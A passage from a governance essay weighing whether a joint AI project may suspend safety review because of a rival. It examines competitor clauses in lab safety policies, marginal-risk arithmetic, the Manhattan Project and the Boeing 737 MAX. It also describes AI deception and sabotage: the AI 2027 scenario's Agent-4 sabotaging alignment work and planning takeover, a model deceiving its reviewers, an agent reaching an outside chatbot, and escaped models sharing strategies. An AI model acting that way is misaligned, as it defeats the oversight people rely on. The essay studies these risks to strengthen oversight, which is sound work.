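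Marginal risk also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. That baseline stays the same however reckless other developers become. If the baseline is instead a competitor's latest model, each careless release makes the next one look more acceptable.

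The table uses the earlier calculation for two independent risks. It sets the project's risk at 20 per cent and assumes that the rival will deploy regardless of what the project does. An absolute limit of 5 per cent would block the release in every row. The last column shows the highest risk a model could pose and still meet a marginal limit of five percentage points.

| Risk from the rival's model | Risk the project's model adds | Total risk after release | Highest own risk the marginal limit allows |
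|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 14 points | 44% | 7% |
| 60% | 8 points | 68% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2 points | 92% | 50% |

The marginal limit permits the release only in the last row, where the world is in the most danger. In that row, it would permit even a model with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Measuring marginal risk can also excuse every developer at once. If two models would each bring about the same disaster, withdrawing only one would not prevent it, so both developers can truthfully say that their marginal risk is zero. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to a worker who developed cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold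 all of them liable.

But the absolute standard has a serious fault too, since it can forbid a release that would make everyone safer. Let *p* and *q* again be the risks from the project's model and the rival's, and *b* the chance that finishing first stops the rival. If the rival is certain to deploy unless the project stops it, releasing the project's model changes the chance of a catastrophe by:

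*p*(1 − *q*) − *bq*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the risk that the project adds, and the second is the risk from the rival that it removes. With *p* at 20 per cent and *q* at 30 per cent, the release adds 14 points and removes up to 24, so it lowers the total if *b* is above about 58 per cent. (This counts only catastrophes and leaves out the harm from a rival that keeps control of its AI.)

Most competitor clauses rely on the first term being small. A company that uses one claims that its model would make a bad situation hardly any worse. The partners who want to suspend the review are making a much bolder claim, that the second term is larger than the first.

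### From an extreme emergency to a competitor clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if they were not ready. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, quote the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor is building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help in the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

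The example is close to the reply the partners in the imaginary case would make. It involves a reckless rival and a reason to think that releasing a model would help stop that rival.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, and the May 2025 version kept the new wording. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small". The other developer no longer had to be clearly bad, and Anthropic's own AI no longer had to be useful against it. Instead of consulting the authorities first, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government to regulate.

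The reason for the exception changed along with its scope. The 2023 text made an exception for a release that might prevent a catastrophe, while the 2024 text required only that the release add little to the risk of one.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such exception. The OpenAI framework of April 2025 introduced one for cases in which another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements under four conditions:

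1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

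Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers capabilities at the Critical level, though OpenAI could adjust a safeguard without abandoning it. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the clause an "escape hatch". It also argues that one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself would be crossed only after the equivalent of about three years of progress. A company that sets its thresholds that late will seldom need to use such a clause.

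Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models among other evidence. Marginal risk can therefore influence a decision even if nobody invokes the clause or announces an adjustment.

Google DeepMind has partly reversed its position. In its February 2025 framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. The later version still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. In it, the company also notes that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. That is true, but it does not by itself establish what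 the company will do if the rest of the industry does not adopt them.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only by implication. Meta's version is especially lenient because a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Two equally dangerous models could therefore each keep the other below the threshold.

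Applied to the imaginary case, where the rival is three months from deployment, the main clauses give different answers.

| Policy | What the rival must have done | Could the partners lower their safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Created an extreme emergency, for example by making a catastrophe imminent | Probably not, unless they had evidence of recklessness as well as speed |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Passed a threshold, or be about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards | Yes, if they believed that the rival's safeguards were weaker and the danger serious |
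| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Not on the strength of an estimate, because OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation |

### What a company would have to know

Companies defend these clauses by arguing, reasonably, that if a dangerous model is already available with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a similar one take time and money without making the world much safer. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitive, but they object that a company would have to establish three things before relying on it, each of which would be difficult.

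Before suspending safety review because of a competitor, a company would first have to know that the competitor's model had crossed a capability threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, the evidence may consist of press releases and test scores that exaggerate what the model can do.

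The company would then have to know that the competitor's safeguards were weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model may see only part of what protects it. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's accurately. A company under pressure to release also has a reason to make generous assumptions about its own safeguards.

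Even with perfect knowledge of the other model, it would still have to show that weaker safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions, on the assumption that the two models are equally capable:

- Bad actors know that the competitor's model would help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They would gain nothing from using both models together.

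They doubt the first two and consider the third unlikely to hold. A terrorist may use the best-known model rather than the least protected one, so weakening the safeguards on a famous product could help someone who would never have found the alternative. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either alone.

Accidents are different because the harm depends on how many people are exposed. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm people who never used the first.

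The marginal argument is weakest for loss of control, which is the main danger in the imaginary case. Williams and colleagues observe that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, a second could double the probability of an escape. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies. The second model would add less risk if both shared a flaw, but anyone relying on this must believe that the rival's model will probably fail for the same reason, which is not a good reason to be less careful.

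The marginal approach has one respectable precedent, in biosecurity. When several laboratories already work with a virus, experts may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, operate under strict regulation. The idea would sound strange in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

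European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a principle called GAMAB (a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good"). This comparison is with good practice, so it raises standards, whereas a competitor clause compares a company with a rival that has fallen short.

### How small exceptions add up

A company could assess marginal risk perfectly and still contribute to a large increase in danger. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. If one company drops its safeguards, the others could quickly follow, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Or many companies could each accept a small increase in risk without anyone noticing the total.

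To illustrate the second process, suppose five developers release models one after another, and each is allowed to add up to five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If all of them use their full allowance, the total risk reaches 25 per cent. The allowance also becomes looser with each release. The first model can have up to a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the fifth can have up to a 6.25 per cent chance, because it adds to the total only in the 80 per cent of cases where the earlier models have not already caused one.

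OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would help, but it sets no minimum. If the competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with slightly stronger ones, and only its own judgement about overall risk would keep it from weakening its safeguards that far.

The condition is also sensitive to error. Imagine two equally careful developers whose safeguards both score 100 on some scale. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 per cent and settles one point above its estimate. The first drops to 91. The second estimates the first's score at about 82 and drops to 83. After three adjustments each, their safeguards have fallen to 63 and 58, although neither meant to be less careful than the other. Sharing information would stop this if the two developers believed each other.

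### Anthropic's third version

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the commitment to pause whenever it could not meet the required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.

The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. It is difficult to persuade competitors or governments to stop at a threshold when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

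Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

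Version 3 presents this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. This argument resembles the reply in the imaginary case, except that Anthropic does not need to claim that its release would stop anyone.

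The new policy therefore separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to meet a demanding standard, with an exception in case rivals were careless. In version 3, it promises less, but the promise does not depend on rivals, and the demanding standard is now a recommendation.

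An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in different competitive situations. If it has a significant lead and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant, it commits to delay. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It does not commit to pausing if a reckless rival is level or ahead, but says it would still consider doing so. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic (2026) stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

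In the imaginary case, a rule like Anthropic's would protect the review while the project was ahead. Once the rival drew level, around the end of the third month, the rule would leave the last month, when the partners would want guidance, to their discretion.

Anthropic still reports absolute risk under its policy, but it no longer promises to stop when that risk is too high. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models and describes any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Some reports require outside review. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

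### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Time was harsher, writing in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

The charge is serious because the pledge was part of an original policy that Anthropic describes as a "forcing function", meant to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. The company says this worked. It developed better filters to meet its standard for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, and it brought the full set of safeguards into force in May 2025. The requirement would probably have had less effect if people had expected it to be dropped once it became burdensome.

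In Anthropic's defense, the policy allowed for emergencies from the start, and since 2024 it had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless. Anyone who read those clauses would have known that whether the company paused could depend on its rivals. Anthropic also notes that it could have kept the old promise on paper by defining safeguards for advanced models that were easy to meet. Changing the policy openly, before its models were that advanced, was more honest. It was also convenient, because the company never had to choose between keeping its pledge and keeping up with its rivals.

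Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that the change was understandable but that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Williams and colleagues had used nearly the same image for competitor clauses. Even if a threshold is in the wrong place, somebody has to notice when a model crosses it.

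Events later in 2026 make Kaplan's argument look a little too sweeping, since a leading company can evidently stop for a while without its competitors' agreement. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for about two weeks in August. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

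But these pauses were short and followed OpenAI's own failures, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing the lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "pacing" their work but neither was stopping. Anthropic said that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

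### OpenAI's rewrite and the European code

OpenAI's competitor clause has an uncertain future. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the possibility that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking.

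Meanwhile, the old framework stayed in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, and linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal to build towards, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework for them.

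OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short of the standard. That rule is worded in terms of absolute risk, and the newspaper's detailed account mentions no allowance for careless competitors. However, a document about day-to-day safeguards would not necessarily repeat one. It is unclear whether the clause will remain after the rewrite.

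On 30 November, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. If every leading developer met the same standards, companies would have little need for a competitor clause. The White House Accord is voluntary and does not guarantee that every developer will meet them.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code distinguishes security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which limit the harm it can do when it runs. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing companies to compare their security risks with those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free. They found it less clear whether companies may also compare their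 safety risks with those of competitors.

The distinction between absolute and marginal risk would be useful in a joint project. Guarding a model's weights closely may well achieve little once equally capable weights are public, but their release does not make a deceptive model any less deceptive.

A company's voluntary clause also cannot release it from legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses European and Californian law, says that the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, partly to cover practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could relax only those extra practices in response to a rival.

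### From a company to a joint project

The difficulties that Williams and colleagues describe would be at least as serious for a joint project as for a company. Spies may be able to estimate the rival's progress, but even the rival may not know how well its safeguards work.

Other parts of the company policies fit the project's case badly. Anthropic's claim that it would add only a small amount of risk assumed that others had a comparable model, or soon would. The project's model is more capable than any in use, so the project can't point to a similar one until the rival deploys. At most, the marginal argument would let the project lower its safeguards after the rival had released a dangerous system. The partners want to release first, so they need to show that finishing first would prevent harm. Among these clauses, only the example in Anthropic's 2023 policy covered that situation, and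 the policy required an extreme emergency.

Consulting the government would also mean something different in a joint project, whose partners may be governments themselves. For Anthropic in 2023, it meant asking somebody outside the company, with other interests and perhaps better information. An equivalent check might come from consulting countries outside the project. They would share the danger of a hasty release without having a vote on it, and would probably resent learning of the decision afterwards.

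OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is harder to carry over. The evidence about the rival would probably be secret, and announcing that the project had relaxed its safeguards might make the rival hurry. The partners could instead tell the outside reviewers and publish the decision later. This would preserve a record of who lowered the standard and why, though it would restrain the partners less than an immediate public announcement.

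It would at least be harder for a joint project to change its rules unilaterally. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, which the board can reverse. Leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under Forethought's draft treaty, not even the United States could approve a new scaling policy alone.

The commercial reasons for a competitor clause matter less to governments. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may lose customers, and eventually the money to do safety research. States can pay for safeguards out of taxes, and can cut a rival's supply of chips, which no company can do by itself. Governments still care about time, but some safeguards take more of it than others. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20 per cent to the computing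 they need. If computing were the only limit, switching off the monitoring would shorten thirteen weeks of work by a little over two. The partners would save much less time that way than by dropping the review, and would lose their best chance of noticing a dangerous model during training.

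## A fixed exemption or judgment in the crisis

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, but the partners in a joint project could write the exemption into a treaty that no single partner can change. The treaty would then bind them even when suspending the review was the right choice, as it was in the worked calculation when, for example, alignment was easy or the review was useless. Someone could accept that result and still want a fixed rule, because the partners have to decide without knowing which situation they are in.

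Supporters of a fixed rule doubt that anyone would decide well under these conditions. Reports about a rival may be wrong. The partners who want to release the model would help judge whether there is an emergency. An exception for emergencies would also give everyone tired of the review a reason to find one. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

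An exception can also apply far more often than its drafters intended. Suppose the treaty allowed suspension whenever a rival was less than three months behind. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading company enters 2027 with two strong competitors, each only one month behind. The company could suspend its review on the first day and keep it suspended for as long as either rival stayed within three months.

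### What a false alarm costs

Suppose an alarm is true if the rival is as close as the worked calculation assumed, and false if no rival is near enough to matter. After a false alarm, the project goes first whatever it does, so the expected loss is just the chance that its own model causes a catastrophe. In the easy case, suspending the review raises that loss from 0.01 to 0.03. After a true alarm, it lowers the loss from 0.173 to 0.091. If *t* is the chance that the alarm is true, suspension pays when:

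0.082*t* > 0.02(1 − *t*)

This gives a *t* of about 20 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases, still on the assumption that finishing first is certain to stop the rival. In the last column, the rival is so close that it would have an 80 per cent chance of beating a project that completed its review, instead of 50 per cent.

| Case | Suspending on a true alarm | Suspending on a false alarm | How often alarms must be true | The same, with a closer rival |
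|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | gains 0.08 | costs 0.02 | 20% | 10% |
| Middling | costs 0.02 | costs 0.25 | never pays | 61% |
| Hard alignment | costs 0.09 | costs 0.25 | never pays | 93% |
| Hard, with a useless review | gains 0.02 | no difference | any | any |

If alignment is easy, the partners can suspend review on quite unreliable intelligence, because an unreviewed model is unlikely to do much harm. If alignment is moderately difficult, suspension is a mistake even when the alarm is true, and more than ten times as bad when it is false. Suspension can be justified if the rival is closer, but only if the alarm is true at least 61 per cent of the time. That threshold rises to 86 per cent if finishing first has only an even chance of stopping the rival.

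The partners may not know how hard alignment is either. Suppose that 60 per cent of alarms are true, and that the rival would win half the races against a reviewed project. Suspending the review then gains 0.041 on average if alignment is easy and loses 0.112 if it is middling. Partners who are unsure which it is should suspend the review only if they are at least 73 per cent confident that alignment is easy. In the imaginary case, the reviewers have just caught the model deceiving them, so that much confidence would be hard to justify.

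### The German bomb

In 1942, American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They set up an informal network to investigate, but it learned little of use (Houghton, 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). In the summer of 1943, the government gave control of all atomic intelligence to General Leslie Groves, who already ran the American bomb project. American officials believed that the German project was well ahead of theirs.

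In fact, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Nautilus reports that they doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war and spent the money on the V-2 rocket instead. The belief in a German lead influenced even people with strong misgivings. Hans Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb was terrible, but he worked on it because he assumed German scientists had had the same idea.

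The Americans learned that the alarm was false in November 1944, when Strasbourg fell and the Alsos Mission, Groves's team of investigators, seized German documents there. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, who led the mission's scientists, as later writing that it succeeded only because they arrived before anyone could remove or tamper with the evidence. By then the alarm had been false for nearly two years, long enough for five four-month reviews. Correcting it also required an invading army, which the partners in the imaginary case could hardly count on having.

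Britain may have had better intelligence much earlier. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) presents Peter Watson's claim that by the summer of 1942 an informant at the Vemork plant in Norway had told the British where its heavy water was going. It went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig, which suggested that the German work was still experimental. Watson says the British did not share this with the Americans. Two delivery addresses are thin evidence, and their meaning is clearer in hindsight. Still, a partner in a joint project could also withhold intelligence about a rival if it had the best spies and was the most eager to release.

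Groves both ran the project and controlled the intelligence about its rival, an arrangement that supporters of a fixed rule distrust. His investigators still found that the alarm about Germany was false, and they convinced the country's leaders. This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome can judge an alarm honestly. But the project carried on after that finding, even though it was still eight months from having a bomb to test. Its aim had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb first, against Japan.

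The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944 because the German threat had been his only reason for being there. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that others who had joined for the same reason stayed, many because they wanted to see whether the theory worked, some because they expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos made Rotblat promise not to discuss why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

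A suspended safety review could easily stay suspended. If a treaty allows suspension at all, the power should lapse after a few weeks unless the partners vote to renew it, and the staff should be free to say that the emergency is over.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. It gave 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets first tested one in 1949. Houghton blames this partly on analysts basing their estimates on the American and German projects instead of information from inside the Soviet Union. Estimates of a foreign AI project could have the same weakness, since they also concern what its scientists might achieve later.

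This second kind of error does little to support the case for an emergency exception. If the partners do not know that a rival is close, they will not suspend review, even if the treaty allows it.

### A committee vote in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a committee that has to make nearly the same choice as the partners. The scenario is fiction, but it draws on forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises. A company called OpenBrain leads the AI race, two months ahead of a Chinese rival, and uses its most advanced system, Agent-4, to do its AI research. Researchers find that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for reading its internal states also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires.

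The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up the lead. The decision goes to a committee of company leaders and government officials, and the story has two endings.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains the model a little and adjusts its written rules, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. When the rival falls three months behind, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" This version ends with the AI killing everyone.

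In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its work. Because the copies cannot agree on a story, they contradict one another, which finally gives the company enough evidence to shut the system down. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown.

In AI 2027, humanity's survival depends on whether two committee members change their votes, which is a vivid argument for not leaving the decision to a vote. The scenario is not evidence that slowing down would be right in reality, because its writers decided in advance that Agent-4 was dangerous. If they had made its odd behaviour a harmless quirk, the vote to continue might have looked sensible. They do think slowing down was the better choice, although they do not recommend everything that follows in either ending. They also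 think a real company could plausibly miss such scheming by an AI altogether, in which case neither a fixed rule nor a committee would help.

The compromise is the more useful part of the story. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, proposes extra training and better monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. Nobody has to vote against safety, and the warning signs go away. A treaty that forbade only the suspension of safety review would not prevent this compromise.

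### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The most detailed account of the certification is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

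In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the new, larger engines affected the aircraft's stability. Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, and did not tell pilots that the software existed. It also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

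Nobody suspended the certification, but the FAA had delegated parts of it to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to avoid stricter certification and additional pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing system. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test pilot's result with the FAA and was not required to.

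FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the rules were flawed.

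The case shows supporters of the exemption that a review can remain in force and still fail under competitive pressure. The treaty would therefore also have to protect the reviewers by keeping them independent of the developers, giving them every relevant test result, and stopping managers from overruling them without leaving a record. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the United States did, which suggests that including reviewers from countries with less at stake in the project's success would help.

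The Boeing case is little help in deciding whether fear of a rival could ever justify a weaker review, because Airbus threatened Boeing's sales and nobody thought an Airbus success would be a catastrophe.

### When a fixed rule could fail

No treaty can foresee every rival, and a rule without exceptions would forbid release in at least two situations where it is hard to see why anyone would want that. In the first, the rival has already released its system, the system is shutting down hospitals and power stations, and only the project's unreviewed model could stop it. The danger would then be a fact instead of an estimate, and waiting four months could be disastrous. In the second, the reviewers have finished every important test and need three more weeks to write up their findings.

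The partners might also break the rule. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say AI companies want verified rules that bind all of them, whereas an exemption binds only the project. Partners who expect to lose because of the exemption may prefer to leave, much as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its competitors made no such promise. The project would then lose its kill switches and shared controls as well as its review.

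Under Forethought's design, the model can't be decrypted without two thirds of the nine founders, so a single partner that left would have to start again. But six founders that left together could take the model with them.

Supporters can answer that partners who would leave a treaty to avoid four months of testing would also abuse any exception to it. That is probably true of some partners, but others might stay in a treaty that let them shorten the review and leave one that did not. Policymakers therefore have to compare a strict rule that might collapse with a weaker one that would last.

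Partners are also more likely to keep a strict rule if they have another way to protect themselves. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the American government takes over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which leaves OpenBrain with five times as much as its Chinese rival. The extra computing power makes up for much of the lead OpenBrain loses by slowing down, but the arrangement also concentrates a frightening amount of power in one committee. A joint project could plan something milder, such as a reserve of chips that the partners release to it in an emergency.

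### Four possible rules

The partners could write at least four rules into the treaty. They could forbid suspension altogether, allow the review to shrink to a guaranteed minimum, allow suspension only with the reviewers' consent, or tie the safety standard to the danger from the rival. The table gives the expected loss from each course of action in the middle case, where finishing first stops the rival. The inputs are the same as before, plus the assumption that a ten-week review cuts the project's risk to 12 per cent.

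| What the partners do | Expected loss after a true alarm | Expected loss after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the full review | 0.350 | **0.050** |
| Complete a ten-week review | **0.321** | 0.120 |
| Suspend the review | 0.370 | 0.300 |

If the treaty forbids suspension, the reviewers in the hypothetical case get their four months, and the rival may deploy a month before they finish. The partners could spend that time repairing their own networks, restricting the rival's chip supply and trying to persuade it to wait. Outsiders can check compliance with this rule more easily than with any of the others, since they only need to confirm that the review is continuing and that the project has not released the model. The rule also gives the partners nothing to argue about, provided the treaty sets the standard for passing the review as well as requiring one.

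A guaranteed minimum gives up some safety after a false alarm in return for a better chance against a real rival. If half of all alarms are true, the average loss is 0.200 with the full review and 0.221 with a ten-week minimum. The full review therefore looks better if the partners obey the rule. But if they would break it and release an unreviewed model in more than about 15 per cent of emergencies, a ten-week minimum that they always respected would be safer.

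In the imaginary case, the difference between the two rules is smaller than it looks from the numbers. The minimum would require an explanation of the deception, so the project could release the model early only if the reviewers found a harmless explanation within ten weeks. The greater danger is that partners would come to treat the minimum as normal and declare an emergency for every model.

Requiring the reviewers' consent gives the decision to the people who know most about the project's model, which makes sense because the case for suspension depends heavily on whether alignment is easy. But they would have to judge that very accurately. Suppose that half of all emergencies involve easy alignment and half middling, and that half of all alarms are false. If the reviewers consent whenever they think alignment is easy, they have to be right about 81 per cent of the time to do better than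 a rule that forbids suspension. Even perfect judgement would lower the average loss by only 0.015.

The result is quite different if the rival would win four races in five against a developer that completes a full review. If finishing first were certain to stop the rival, reviewers who decided by coin toss whether to suspend the review would do better than a ban on suspension. If finishing first had only an even chance of stopping the rival, reviewers would again have to be right 77 per cent of the time to do better than the ban.

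Reviewers would probably refuse too often, because people would blame them for letting through a dangerous model but seldom for a rival's victory. In the imaginary case, they would almost certainly refuse, because they cannot yet explain the deception. The partners would then press them to change their minds, and the history of the 737 MAX suggests that some would give way.

A moving standard would follow the worked calculation most closely, since it would allow more risk from the project's model when the rival's was more dangerous. It would also depend most on guesswork. In the middling case, if the rival's model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, suspending review is justified only when the project's unreviewed model has less than a 22 per cent chance of causing one. If the rival's chance is 70 per cent, the limit rises to 33 per cent. A project whose model had a 30 per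 cent chance would therefore have to hold it back under the lower estimate of the rival's risk but could release it under the higher one.

Nobody in the imaginary case can say whether the rival's figure is nearer 30 or 70 per cent. The partners who wanted to release would argue for 70, and the reviewers could not prove them wrong. The standard would be much harder to abuse if it changed only in response to harm that outsiders could observe, such as an attack already under way. It would then cover the emergency that a strict rule handles worst, but the review would stay in force in the imaginary case because the rival has not yet deployed anything.
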